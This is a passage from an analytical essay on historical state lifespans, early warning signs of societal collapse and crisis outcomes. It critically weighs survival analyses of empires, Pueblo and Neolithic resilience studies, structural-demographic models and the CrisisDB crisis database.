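Small samples explain part of the disagreement. In the illustration above, where the hazard rises from 0.2 to 0.5 percent, the survival curve differs from an exponential curve with the same mean by at most 9 percentage points. With 41 empires, the corrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects the exponential only if the gap is at least about 17 points, so Arbesman had little chance of detecting aging this strong. With 168 empires the threshold is about 8 points, so Ciliberti had a somewhat better than even chance. With 324 states it is about 6 points, and the test would usually detect the aging.

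But sample size cannot explain all of the disagreement. Ciliberti's gap was only about 5 points, which is mild evidence against aging as strong as in the illustration. The rest probably comes from which polities the researchers included and how they dated them.

Ciliberti's database includes several empires that lasted only a few years, among them Queen Zenobia's kingdom of Palmyra, the First Mexican Empire and the Third Reich. The last two are too recent for the sample that Scheffer and colleagues took from MOROS. Kemp also requires a state to have institutions that can function without the ruler's charisma. A conqueror's realm that fell apart when the conqueror died might not qualify. Excluding such realms lowers the measured risk for young states, so their apparent advantage could partly result from the definition of a state. But this requirement mostly removes polities that would have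 ended within a ruler's lifetime, so it does not readily explain why the risk kept rising through a state's second century.

MOROS also leaves out some of the longest-lived polities. Kemp excluded thirty doubtful cases, including Elam and Venice, which each lasted over a thousand years in Ciliberti's data. Their absence makes old states look somewhat more vulnerable, but has little effect on the rise in the first two centuries.

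The studies also define the start and end of an empire differently. Taagepera estimated each empire's maximum stable size, disregarding its briefest peaks, and measured its duration from when it first reached 80 percent of that size to when it later fell to 50 percent. Egypt's New Kingdom, for example, lasted 500 years by this measure, from around 1500 BC to around 1000 BC. This method leaves out an empire's growth, when a benefit of youth would be strongest. It also counts an empire as finished when it has lost half its territory, even if the government survives. Arbesman's list has the Byzantine Empire lasting 350 years from AD 395, so it ends seven centuries before the Ottomans took Constantinople. His hazard of 0.45 percent a year is therefore closer to the risk of a large territorial loss than to the risk of termination.

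No choice of date is clearly right. The BBC article lists three possible endings for the Byzantine Empire: its losses to the Islamic caliphates in the seventh century, the sack of Constantinople in 1204 and the fall of the city in 1453. Counted from 395, the empire lasted 809 years if it ended in 1204 and 1,058 years if it ended in 1453.

Researchers must also decide when a new regime counts as a new state. In *Size and duration of empires* (1978), a companion paper, Taagepera asked whether the Soviet Union was the same empire as tsarist Russia and whether Alexander the Great created an empire or merely seized Persia's. He treated successive empires in the same region as distinct if the breakdown between them lasted more than 30 percent as long as the first empire, a threshold he admitted was arbitrary. Egypt's Old Kingdom lasted about five centuries, and the gap before the Middle Kingdom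 lasted about 2.7 centuries, or 54 percent as long, so he counted two empires.

The choice between counting states and counting regimes matters most for China. Ciliberti counts each Chinese dynasty separately, but treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as long-lived polities despite their many changes of ruling family. Imperial China can be counted as one state that lasted more than 2,100 years, from 221 BC to AD 1912, or as 22 dynasties that lasted roughly a century each. Splitting a long-lived state into regimes raises the measured hazard because it replaces one long lifespan with many short ones.

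An upper limit on how long Chinese dynasties lasted does not necessarily mean that their risk of ending rose with age. Chi Xu, another co-author of the study by Scheffer and colleagues, notes that dynasties of the past two millennia lasted at most about 300 years, and suggests that this reflects a general tendency of societies to age. But if dynasties faced a constant hazard and lasted a century on average, only one in twenty would pass 300 years, or about one of the 22 dynasties. An earlier study of these 22 dynasties, which Kemp describes, found that their lifespans followed a power law, which means that the hazard fell with age. Researchers have therefore reported constant, rising and falling risks for different samples of past polities.

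The evidence for aging is stronger than Arbesman's evidence against it, since his sample was small and clearly departed from a constant hazard only in having too few early endings. Ciliberti's result challenges the case for aging more seriously. Applying several definitions of a state to the same list and comparing the resulting hazards could show how much of the disagreement depends on definitions. Until that is done, 0.3 to 0.5 percent a year is a reasonable average hazard for large premodern polities, but how the hazard changes with age is uncertain.

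### Size before the end

Ciliberti also looked at whether empires shrank before they ended, measuring an empire's size by the number of present-day countries whose territory it included. This measure is crude, since Luxembourg counts as much as Russia, but the results resemble Taagepera's area measurements for Rome and several other empires. Ciliberti then rescaled every lifespan to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the sizes at each point.

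The average empire started at about two-thirds of its maximum size. It grew for the first 80 percent of its life, then shrank, but still ended close to its average size over its lifetime. The shrinkage came mainly from empires that lasted more than three centuries. Shorter-lived empires grew to about one and a half times their starting size and stayed there until they ended.

A state that holds its territory until a sudden end fits the idea of metastability better than one that shrinks steadily. Ciliberti concludes that such endings are most likely caused by rare external events, such as a massive invasion, a climate crisis or a natural catastrophe. In Ciliberti's model, growth depends on expansion at the borders and pressure from neighbors. The model fits the short-lived empires even without outside shocks, and Ciliberti infers that major shocks must come less often than once every few centuries.

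But territory is a poor measure of resilience. A government can run out of money or lose its army's loyalty while keeping its provinces, so the barrier to collapse can fall without any change in territory. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked with Scheffer, told Washington State University that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. Ciliberti's size data are compatible with both views because they don't measure the severity of the final shock or how large a shock the empire could have withstood.

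Size does not seem to have made empires last longer either. Bennett, Mutch and colleagues (2025) used *Cliopatria*, a map database of more than 1,600 polities, to plot the size and duration of nearly 700 that reached at least 100,000 square kilometers and lasted at least 50 years. Polities became much larger after 500 BC but not more durable, and most of them, including the largest, lasted only a few centuries. The researchers caution that ancient borders may appear stable for hundreds of years because records are lacking.

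### From states to civilization

The empires Ciliberti studied had a 29 percent chance of ending in any given century. It would be a mistake to apply that rate to technological civilization, because the end of a state is usually a much smaller event than the collapse of a civilization.

In his book *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp distinguishes the collapse of a government, an economy and a population, and reserves "societal collapse" for cases in which all these systems fail together, fairly quickly and for a long time. Mycenaean Greece, for example, suffered a lasting loss of government, writing and monumental building, and its population fell. MOROS also counts a change of dynasty in China as a termination, though it could leave farming and writing untouched. Kemp marked the dynastic changes but has not yet recorded what each termination involved, so the dataset does not show what share of terminations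 were societal collapses. If the share were one in ten, Ciliberti's rate of 0.34 percent a year would become 0.034 percent, or about one societal collapse per state every 3,000 years. Kemp notes that even in a full collapse, many communities survived and some prospered.

States also ended because thriving neighbors absorbed them. Taagepera observes that between 608 and 525 BC, every surviving empire west of China disappeared as the Medes and then the Persians expanded. A survival analysis would record a burst of terminations, but the region's cities survived, and Babylon remained a great city under Persian kings. Bennett and colleagues find this pattern throughout their data, where a sharp fall in the number of polities typically means that an empire has absorbed its neighbors. Individual states can therefore face a high risk of ending while population, trade and the total area under organized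 government grow.

For a whole civilization to collapse, many states would have to collapse within a short time. Kemp uses 1177 BC as a rough date for one such collapse, that of a network of Bronze Age states, which took decades. Neighboring states share droughts, epidemics and enemies, so their fates are not independent. If they were, and ten states each had a 29 percent chance of ending in a century, the chance that all ten would end in the same century would be less than one in 200,000. The chance of a joint collapse thus depends mostly on how closely the states' fates are linked, which cannot be determined from a list of individual lifespans.

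One could instead treat the world's societies as a single system. Harper remarks that this system has never collapsed as a whole. If it is 5,000 years old, a constant hazard of collapse above about 0.06 percent a year would have given it less than a 5 percent chance of lasting until now. But societies in the Americas and Eurasia had almost no contact for most of that time, and none of them depended on modern industry. If the relevant system is industrial civilization, which is about 250 years old, the same reasoning rules out only hazards above about 1.2 percent a year. That limit is too loose to be useful, since it allows a hazard of 1 percent a year, which would give civilization only a 37 percent chance of surviving another century.

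The finding that risk rises with age is even harder to apply to global civilization. To say that it is past its low-risk early period, we would need to know when it began. It is more than two centuries old if it began with the Industrial Revolution, but well under two centuries old if it began at the end of the Second World War. Kemp considers it unclear whether the pattern applies to today's world system. Scheffer expects that the mechanisms that destabilized earlier societies still operate, and lists unfairness and scarcity among the sources of discontent. He may be right, but that would need separate evidence, because the lifespans alone do not show what caused the risk to rise.

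Inferring the risk of extinction from these datasets is a still larger step. No termination in them caused human extinction, and the datasets could not include one that did, since somebody had to survive to record it. The rate at which dynasties and empires ended therefore cannot be used to estimate the extinction hazard in the formulas for which exit comes first.

The lifespans are more informative about plans that rely on a single government. At Ciliberti's rate, a world government trying to hold technology on a plateau for 2,000 years would have about one chance in 800 of lasting that long. Its lack of outside rivals and its surveillance might lower that rate, but it would still face succession disputes, coups and internal division. For even odds of lasting 2,000 years, its risk of ending would have to be about 0.035 percent a year, roughly a tenth of the historical average.

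## Whether societies weaken before they fall

Lifespans alone cannot show whether states became easier to topple as they aged, so evidence about resilience has to come from how societies behaved before they fell. A society that was losing resilience should have taken longer and longer to recover from ordinary setbacks. Archaeologists have reported this pattern in the building timber of Pueblo villages and in radiocarbon dates from Neolithic Europe, although chance and patchy records can also produce it.

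### Slow recovery as a warning

A ball in a steep-sided hollow rolls back quickly after a push. As the hollow becomes shallower, its sides usually flatten too, and the ball takes longer to return. Ecologists and climate scientists call this slower recovery critical slowing down. They expect it when a system nears a tipping point, the threshold at which the hollow disappears and the ball rolls elsewhere.

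Let x be the ball's distance from its resting place. For small pushes,

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

where λ is the recovery rate, dW is a random push and σ sets the size of the pushes. If someone measures x once a year, it follows that

autocorrelation = exp(−λ)

variance = σ²/(2λ)

Autocorrelation here means the correlation between one year's value and the next. When λ is 1 per year, a disturbance shrinks by half in about eight months and the autocorrelation is 0.37. When λ drops to 0.1, the same recovery takes about seven years, the autocorrelation rises to 0.90 and the variance grows tenfold. A researcher who cannot measure resilience can therefore look for a rise in autocorrelation and variance.

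Slow recovery and a high risk of escape often occur together, but they are separate, and a slight slowdown can accompany a large rise in risk. *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (Chekroun and Lucarini, 2026) works out a simple case in which the recovery rate falls with the square root of the distance to the tipping point, while the height of the barrier to escape falls with the distance to the power of 1.5. Halving the distance cuts the recovery rate by only 29 percent but lowers the barrier by 65 percent. If the barrier started at ten times the strength of the disturbances, escape becomes about 450 times as frequent by Kramers' formula.

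Boettiger and Hastings (2013) argue in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* that there is no slowdown to detect if the barrier keeps its height and the ball escapes through a rare run of pushes. The same applies when one huge disturbance pushes the ball over the barrier, which *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) classifies as shock-induced tipping. Critical slowing down is therefore a test specifically for an eroding barrier, and a metastable society with a fixed barrier could collapse without showing this slowdown.

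### Timber from Pueblo villages

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, applied this test to farming societies in what is now the southwestern United States, from about AD 500 to 1300. If a beam from a ruined house still has its outermost ring, the ring gives the year the tree was felled, so the number of trees felled each year serves as a measure of building. They reason that insecurity, unrest and doubts about the future would have disturbed normal building, though they accept that tree felling is only an indirect sign of how people felt about their society.

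Building came in bursts. Between them, communities broke up, and people changed their pottery, their architecture and where they lived. Some of these breaks may have been reorganizations without great loss of population or complexity, which Tainter might not count as collapses.

For each burst, the researchers marked by eye the year building began to collapse and discarded the data from the collapse. They subtracted the long-term trend, then calculated the autocorrelation and standard deviation of the remaining fluctuations within a moving window, usually 60 years long. To see how often chance would produce a similar rise, they compared each series with 1,000 randomized versions that had the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations. Autocorrelation and variance rose before four of the five breaks, and the probability of such a set of rises in autocorrelation by chance was 0.0038. Changing the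 length of the window or the amount of smoothing made little difference. Other archaeological evidence shows that violence increased toward the end of three of the periods.

The exception is the most famous break, when all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region in the late 1200s. The indicators moved erratically in the decades before, perhaps because the series was short, and the climate worsened severely around the time the farmers left. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the departure to climate and outside social pressures.

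Growing samples could explain part of the rise in the other four cases. The analysis covered phases in which building was increasing, so the number of dated beams per year also rose, and accidents of survival matter less when there are more beams. Suppose that true building activity varies by 20 percent around its trend and has an autocorrelation of 0.5. With an average of ten beams a year, random variation in the counts lowers the measured autocorrelation to about 0.14. With 100 beams a year it is 0.40, even though the society has not changed. Comparing the results with randomized series would not reveal this problem, because randomizing spreads the noise evenly over the whole period.

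### Radiocarbon dates from Neolithic Europe

Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016), in *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, looked for the same signs in the archaeological record of nine regions from 8,000 to 4,000 years ago. Populations there grew rapidly after farming arrived and later crashed. There was no census, so they estimated population from radiocarbon dates. Radiocarbon dating a bone, seed or piece of charcoal gives a probability for each of many calendar years. Adding up these probabilities for every dated sample in a region gives a curve that should be higher when more people were leaving remains behind.

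In seven of the nine regions, the autocorrelation and variance of this curve increased before the population collapsed. In the Paris Basin, according to IFLScience, the population grew fairly steadily for more than 1,200 years before crashing about 6,225 years ago. Warning signs appeared 6,800 and 6,300 years ago, roughly 575 and 75 years before the crash.

This record is much rougher than tree rings. A single date can spread over a century or more, so neighboring years on the curve share many of the same samples, which is enough to make them autocorrelated. The spread also varies between centuries with past levels of radiocarbon in the atmosphere. Downey and colleagues simulated these effects, along with uneven sampling and the decay of older material, and concluded that they were unlikely to explain the pattern.

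Cemeteries offer a partial check on the population curve, since a growing population buries a larger share of young people. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* compares the two kinds of evidence and finds that both show growth after farming arrived. The cemeteries also show a dip about 1,200 years later, but it is not statistically significant. The cemetery evidence is therefore weaker for the crash than for the growth, which is a problem because the warning signs matter only if the crash happened.

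### False alarms

Researchers often test warning signs on cases that they already know ended in collapse, which can mislead them. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated 1,000 populations that die out if their numbers fall below a threshold. They held conditions constant so that no population was approaching a tipping point. Even so, 266 fell below the threshold by chance, and these were more likely than the simulated populations in general to show rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand. A population that crosses by chance does so through several drops in quick succession, and if those drops fill enough of the moving window used to measure these signs, they look like slow recovery.

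A prosecutor makes a similar mistake by arguing that a suspect is probably guilty because only a small fraction of innocent people would match the witness's description. In a large city, several innocent people may match it. Likewise, a long history contains many chances for an unlikely collapse, and archaeologists study the collapses that happened.

This bias probably does not account for the Pueblo result by itself. Chance escapes are fast, whereas the Pueblo indicators rose over decades, and Scheffer and colleagues excluded the years when building was declining. But every period they studied ended in a break, so their data cannot show how often the same signs appear in societies that continue without one. False alarms could be common. In the simulations of *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), a variance test set to catch 90 percent of approaching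 tipping points also gave a false alarm in 49 percent of cases where none was approaching. If one society in ten were approaching a tipping point, only about 17 percent of the test's alarms would be correct.

Warning signs can even appear in a system whose underlying recovery rates never change. Chekroun and Lucarini describe one with two variables, in which disturbing one temporarily amplifies the other. As they strengthened this interaction, the variance grew about a thousandfold and the autocorrelation reached 0.9997, although the system was no closer to a tipping point.

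A real warning signal may also precede a change other than collapse. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) compares two parts of the US Southwest in the 1200s, using the sizes of more than 2,500 dwellings and other residential buildings. In the Mesa Verde region, the entire population of 20,000 or more left. In the Zuni region, people stayed, but within a generation they moved from scattered houses into planned towns with up to 1,500 rooms. Settlement sizes became more varied before both changes. Public buildings also became more varied in size in the Mesa Verde region, but not in the Zuni region. The researchers interpret this added variation as a sign of unstable religious and political institutions.

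The Mesa Verde departure was part of the same emigration for which Scheffer and colleagues found no internal warning. They followed yearly building over a wide area, while the Mesa Verde study compared settlements within a few long periods. Still, a test of whether a society was weakening is not very dependable if the result for the best-documented case depends on which indicator is used.

### Why resilience might fall

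Tainter argues that societies collapse because complexity brings diminishing returns. Societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, roads and records, which they must then maintain. They tend to use the easiest and most effective solutions first, so each further addition takes more resources and achieves less. Eventually, upkeep leaves so little for emergencies that a shock the society could once have absorbed can bring it down. Many of its people may also be better off without a government whose taxes outweigh its services.

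Rome is his best-known example. Conquest at first paid for itself, and after seizing the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC, Rome stopped taxing its citizens in Italy. Once it had run out of rich neighbors to plunder, it had to pay for distant garrisons out of yearly taxes. Emperors paid for emergencies by putting less silver in the coins, until the main silver coin of the late 260s was only a few percent silver. The theory explains how a society could lose resilience over a long period even if the shocks it faced did not change. But it is hard to test, because complexity has no agreed unit of measurement and a historian who knows that a society collapsed can usually find some expense that had stopped paying off.

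The causes in structural-demographic theory are easier to measure. The sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed the theory, and Peter Turchin developed it into a general account of agrarian states. When a population grows faster than its food supply, wages fall and rents rise. Ordinary people become poorer, but landowners prosper, and the elite grows until there are too few offices and estates for its members. Those who miss out form rival factions and seek popular support. Meanwhile, the state has more people to pay and more unrest to suppress, but its richest subjects resist taxation.

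Turchin multiplies measures of popular hardship, competition within the elite and weakness in state finances to get an index of political stress. If all three rise by half, the index more than triples, but if one is close to zero, the index stays low however bad the others are. The theory is therefore more specific than a general claim that societies age. It also differs from Tainter's in predicting a recovery. Civil war and disease reduce both the population and the elite, wages recover, and the state becomes more resilient until the pressure builds again, typically over two or three centuries.

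### A simulation of Old World states

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) simulates the elite part of this theory in Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. The map is divided into regions of up to about 25,000 square kilometers. In each state, farmers support a warrior elite, for whom Bennett reserves 5 percent of the population that the land can feed. A state can annex a region if it can send 20 percent more warriors there than the current owner can. The number it can send falls steeply with distance, because the officers who carry supplies need supplies themselves. When a state can expand no further, its elite keeps growing. Once the warriors in any region reach 85 percent of the number that region can support, the state splits in two and the halves go to war.

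Under this rule, population growth determines when the crisis comes. Bennett sets natural growth at 1.35 percent a year, slowing as a region fills. If nothing interferes, a warrior class that starts at 0.7 percent of its limit takes about 500 years to reach the threshold, and one that starts at 28 percent takes about 200. Bennett reports roughly these lifespans for isolated states and for the successors that emerge from their civil wars with larger populations, respectively. War delays the crisis by killing warriors, and conquest delays it by making room for more.

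Over 32 runs, 30 percent of the simulated states ended in an internal crisis, and other states annexed the rest. The largest empires all ended in internal crises, because few rivals were strong enough to conquer them. The simulation accounts for 73 percent of the geographical variation in how common large states were over the 3,000 years.

The model's impressive match with history does not confirm that elite competition caused real states to fall. Bennett wrote the 85 percent rule into the program and adjusted several other numbers to fit the historical record. The 30 percent figure therefore follows from the theory and these settings, and no historian has checked it by counting real cases. An earlier model by Turchin and colleagues had no growing elite, and its states gained and lost cooperative traits at random, yet it accounted for up to 65 percent of the variation.

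In the simulation, a state loses land when a neighbor can bring more warriors to the border, which can happen because the neighbor has grown or because the state has just fought a civil war. The 70 percent therefore also doesn't mean that most states stayed strong until the end.

### One curve for fourteen empires

A more recent model makes decline a matter of rising costs. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, propose the equation

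dx/dt = rx(1 − exp(αt))

Here x is an empire's territory as a share of its maximum, r is its basic rate of expansion, and t is the number of years since its peak (negative before the peak). The term exp(αt) represents the burden of administering and coordinating the empire, which they call the "chronophage," or time-eater. Before the peak, the burden is below 1, so the empire grows. The burden reaches 1 at the peak and then outweighs the gains from expansion, so the empire shrinks at an increasing rate. For the British Empire, they estimate r at 1.3 percent a year, α at 7 percent a year, and the peak at 1923. With these values, its territory grows by about 1.2 percent a year in 1893 and shrinks by nearly 10 percent a year in 1953.

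Roman and colleagues fitted the equation to fourteen empires, including the Mongol, Spanish and Mughal empires and Nazi Germany. The typical error was between 3 and 11 percent of peak territory. They conclude that the model gives Tainter's theory a quantitative basis.

The equation leaves out much of what Tainter proposed. Its burden depends only on time, not on complexity, and grows at the same rate whether an empire is gaining provinces or losing them. The fitted values are also hard to interpret as administration. The burden doubles about once a month for Imperial Japan but would take about 1,300 years to double for the Islamic Caliphate, rising by less than a fifth over the three centuries of data. Because the burden changes so little, the Caliphate's curve is close to a symmetrical bell, which many other equations could produce.

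The researchers compare the burden with independent data for only three empires. Britain's Colonial Service grew from about 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. By their estimate, that is 5 to 7 percent a year, close to the fitted 7 percent, but most of the growth came after the empire's peak. In Qing China, spending rose by about 2 percent a year, mainly because of large rebellions, which could be shocks as easily as running costs. For Nazi Germany, they use the square root of economic output, and that figure grew by about 3 percent a year. But output measures what a state has available as well as what it must spend, and without the square root the growth rate would be about twice as high and no longer match.

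Their treatment of the data favors gradual decline. They smoothed out several abrupt changes, including a fall in Mongol territory from 24 to 11 million square kilometers between 1309 and 1310, reasoning that such jumps probably come from how historians record territory. This is reasonable for the Mongols, whose empire had been dividing for decades, but less reasonable for Portugal, which lost 90 percent of its territory between 1820 and 1822, because Brazil declared independence in 1822. A theory of collapse has to explain, among other things, whether empires end suddenly, and smoothing removes the evidence. Ciliberti's shorter-lived empires, which kept their territory until they ended, would not fit this curve well.

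The choice of cases has a similar effect. Roman and colleagues say the model applies to empires with one consistent strategy, sustained expansion, local dominance and early growth that took few resources. They exclude Rome, Byzantium, the Ottomans and five others, mostly because these had long plateaus, major reforms or strong rivals. It is fair to limit a model's scope, but nobody could have known in advance that an expanding empire would avoid reform or a plateau. Excluding Rome also removes Tainter's main example.

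All fourteen empires had already declined when the researchers fitted the curve. The equation allows no permanent plateau and no recovery, so under it every empire shrinks toward nothing, whatever the values of r and α. Testing it as a forecast would mean fitting it to the years before each peak and comparing the result with what followed. Cesare Marchetti and Jesse Ausubel had earlier described the expansion of ten of the same empires with a logistic curve, which levels off and stays there. If both equations fit the rise, the rise alone gives little indication that a fall is coming.

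### The size of the final shock

A society that survives a severe shock and later falls to a milder one gives more direct evidence of an eroding barrier. Scheffer and colleagues reconstructed how much of their study area could grow maize each year. Two of the early Pueblo periods ended during poor years, but worse years had passed without a collapse. In a third period, building declined before the drought of the mid-1100s began. These societies had become easier to disrupt, unless something that leaves no trace in tree rings, such as an epidemic, struck at the same time.

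Comparing places is harder than comparing times. Drought affected both Zuni and Mesa Verde in the 1200s, and only Mesa Verde emptied, but the shocks were not equal. Warmer, drier conditions opened new farmland in the Zuni uplands, while crowding in the center of the Mesa Verde region left less land per person. Zuni may have lasted because its institutions were more resilient or because its people had more food.

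The Pueblo evidence therefore supports erosion over decades in several societies and suggests that the erosion was reversible. Autocorrelation was low again early in each new period, sometimes below zero, as if reorganization had restored the barrier. This repeated weakening and recovery fits structural-demographic theory better than it fits a steady decline toward one final collapse. However, the last emigration suggests that a severe enough shock could end a society without decades of visible weakening.

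The same test would be hard to run on industrial civilization because there is too little data. Downey told the University of Maryland that detecting such shifts requires long time sequences. About 250 years of industry can be divided into only four separate windows of the length used for most of the Pueblo periods. The economy has also grown and changed so much in that time that it is unclear what normal condition it would recover to.

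## What followed past crises and collapses

Pueblo communities broke up and regrouped several times before the last farmers left the Four Corners region. If other societies did the same, most crises moved them around within the broad valley of the ball-and-ridge picture. But historians have mostly studied a few famous disasters, such as the fall of Rome. Larger samples suggest that crises had very mixed consequences and that a catastrophic loss of population was uncommon. They provide much less evidence of how often, or how quickly, societies recovered.

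### A database of 168 crises

*All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) presents CrisisDB, a database the team built to avoid relying on famous cases. It is part of Seshat, the historical databank that supplied some of the states in the survival studies. A crisis here is a period when unrest, institutional failure or political instability seems to be rising compared with roughly the previous 50 years. A period can qualify even if nothing terrible happened. The team consulted historians and searched the literature, found about 250 cases, and kept the 168 with enough information, which date from the Bronze Age to the early twentieth century. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but some ended within a year and others lasted more than two centuries.

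For each crisis, the researchers recorded which of 15 consequences occurred, including epidemics, civil war, conquest, the sack of the capital and the killing of the ruler. They also recorded six kinds of reform, such as a wider right to vote. In Seshat, they marked each item as present, absent, disputed or unknown, and noted when they had only inferred the answer. They measured the severity of a crisis by counting its consequences.

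Peter Turchin gave frequencies from an earlier version of the database in his book *End Times*. A review by The Human Journey puts that sample at roughly 100 cases. Dissident Voice's *Ages in Turmoil* (2025) reports these figures:

| Consequence | Share of crises |
|---|---|
| Revolution, civil war or both | 75% |
| Many members of the elite became commoners | nearly two-thirds |
| End of the state, by conquest or breakup | 60% |
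| Population decline | 50% |
| Assassination of the ruler | 40% |
| Major epidemic | 30% |
| Attempt to exterminate an elite group | about 17% |

The 2024 preprint of the CrisisDB article covers all 168 cases. About half involved civil war, and only about 5 percent, or roughly eight, involved collapse, which in CrisisDB means a collapse of population. Seshat's entry for the end of Egypt's Old Kingdom lists collapse as absent, even though the central government fell apart. Turchin's 60 percent measures something different. He counted every state that ended, including those that a neighbor conquered, so his figure is closer to a rate of termination.

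The newer cases include the Russian Revolution, so they are not simply milder than the first hundred. They also include Britain's Chartist movement of the 1830s and 1840s, which campaigned for the vote and never led to civil war.

### No typical crisis

Hoyer and colleagues found that the consequences of crises were uncorrelated with one another. Knowing that a crisis included an epidemic, for instance, would barely help predict whether the capital fell. In the preprint, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2024) also tried to predict the consequences from a society's territory, religion, administrative size and date, with little success. Severe crises were about as likely in 1850 as in 1000 BC. Crises were slightly worse in the second half of a polity's life, which fits the idea that states weaken with age. Some polities lasted for centuries after a severe crisis, and others ended after a minor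 one.

These results bear on whether a society is metastable as a single unit. Suppose that one barrier protected everything, so that population, government and the ruling class all held together until a large enough shock brought them all down. Crises would then have either few consequences or many, and a graph of their severity would have two humps. The severity scores in CrisisDB form roughly a single hump, like a bell curve. Fifteen unrelated risks would produce that shape. If consequence i has probability pᵢ and all are independent, the severity score has

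mean = Σpᵢ

variance = Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

and most crises fall near the mean. It may therefore be better to think of a society as several balls in separate hollows, some of which can escape while others stay put.

However, gaps and errors in the data would also hide a real pattern. In the entry for the Classic Maya collapse, six of the 15 consequences are listed as unknown and six as present. The French Revolution has ten present, so a simple count ranks it as the more severe crisis, although France kept most of its people and cities. The entry for the plague of Justinian in the 540s lists population decline as absent, yet according to its description, Constantinople's population fell from 500,000 to about 200,000. Perhaps the researchers meant the empire as a whole.

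Rare outcomes are especially hard to predict. Suppose that half the societies in the sample were large, and that seven of the eight population collapses happened in large societies. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, so it would not meet the usual threshold for statistical significance. CrisisDB is good evidence against a strong link between most consequences, but it cannot show that population collapse occurs at random.

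### Crises that reform may have averted

Structural-demographic theory attributes crises to popular hardship, competition within the elite and weak state finances. It predicts when a crisis is likely but not how bad it will be. In *Crises Averted*, Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) compare this pattern to a ginkgo leaf, with common causes as the narrow stem and the range of outcomes as the broad fan. They examine four societies whose outcomes were among the mildest.

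In 494 BC, Roman commoners burdened by debt, rent and army service withdrew to a hill outside the city. Over the next two centuries, Rome's leaders created tribunes to represent the commoners, abolished debt bondage and distributed conquered land. In 287 BC they gave the commoners' assembly the power to make law. England's crisis ran from 1819, when the authorities violently broke up a huge protest at Peterloo, to the People's Charter of 1838. Parliament extended the vote to some urban residents and smaller landowners in 1832 and passed a series of labor laws. After Russia lost the Crimean War, Tsar Alexander II (reigned 1855–1881) freed the serfs against the wishes of many nobles.

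The fourth case is the United States from 1914 to 1939. The abstract of *Crises Averted* places it in the "late 20th to early 21st centuries," which must be a slip. *Crises Averted* calls the case the Progressive Era, though historians usually date that era from 1890 to 1914. Hoyer and colleagues begin in 1914 to include a peak of industrial violence, when coal miners were fighting state forces in Colorado, and follow the reforms through the 1930s, including the income tax, union rights, old-age pensions and unemployment insurance. Some industrialists supported change, including John D. Rockefeller Jr., a part owner of the Colorado mines, who began to promote informal bargaining with workers' elected representatives.

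Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) conclude from such cases that governments today should reverse growing inequality and strengthen the state's ability to tax and administer. They also conclude that the richest and most powerful citizens should put long-term stability ahead of short-term gain.

These lessons are plausible, but the study's method cannot establish them. The researchers chose the four cases because they turned out mildly, so the study cannot show whether reform was less common in crises that turned out badly. It mentions that reforms failed in France, which tried to lower grain prices before its revolution, and in Qing China, which let more people pass the civil service examinations without creating more posts. A proper test would compare all societies that tried major reforms with all that did not.

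CrisisDB allows a rough version of that test. Across the 168 crises, the extent of reform was unrelated to severity. If reform usually prevented disaster, the crises with the most reform should have been milder. But the database combines reforms made during a crisis with those made just after it, so two opposite effects could cancel out if early reforms prevent violence and violence forces later reforms.

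Reform followed 65 percent of crises that included a revolution and 23 percent of those that did not. This difference is partly a result of how the researchers define a revolution, which is as a mass attempt to overthrow a government and create new political institutions.

The four societies may also have been in less danger than others. Hoyer and colleagues found little sign of financial trouble in the early Roman state, and only a minor problem in England. That alone could have kept Turchin's stress index low. They accept that lower pressure might explain the mild outcomes, but they did not calculate the index for all four cases.

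All four had recently expanded by conquest, which gave them resources to pay for reform. Rome and England could also send people to colonies, which often did terrible harm to the people already living there. These advantages are at most a partial explanation, because France and Spain also had colonies, and both had revolutions in the same period as the Chartist protests. Ireland lost a larger share of its population to emigration than England did, but had more political violence.

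It is also unclear how much reform England's protesters won. *Crises Averted* describes the Poor Law of 1834 as an attempt to increase support for people who could not work. Seshat's entry on the Chartists, from the same research program, says the law took away aid people had received outside the workhouse. The entry also says that the authorities imprisoned hundreds of protesters and that the movement declined after 1848 without winning the reforms it had sought. Repression may have helped prevent a revolution as much as concessions did.

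Some of the reforms only delayed a crisis. Rome had about 150 years of relative peace before senators murdered the tribune Tiberius Gracchus in 133 BC and a century of civil violence began. Russia had 36 years between Alexander's assassination and the revolution of 1917, and Hoyer and colleagues concede that Russia arguably delayed its crisis instead of averting it. Whether a society counts as having avoided a crisis therefore depends on how long a period is examined.

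Comparing societies that faced the same shock avoids choosing cases by outcome. The Black Death killed a large share of the population in both England and Egypt in the mid-fourteenth century. In England, surviving workers gained higher wages and more freedom, while Egypt's rulers responded mainly with repression. Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating polycrisis*, argue more generally that a society's existing culture, politics and economy shape how much damage a natural shock does. The comparison between England and Egypt is imperfect because they differed in many ways besides how their elites behaved.

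CrisisDB as a whole also probably overstates the share of dangerous periods that ended badly. Resilience points out that a crisis that never happened leaves little mark on history. Researchers are more likely to miss a famine that a competent government relieved than one that brought the government down.

### Population and complexity over the long run

For prehistoric societies, the best evidence on recovery comes from population curves based on radiocarbon dates. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024), the archaeologist Philip Riris and colleagues combined 16 regional studies covering 30,000 years. For each downturn, they measured how well the population resisted the decline and how well it recovered. Populations that had more frequent downturns did better on both measures. Farmers and herders were more vulnerable to downturns than other groups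 but also more resilient overall.

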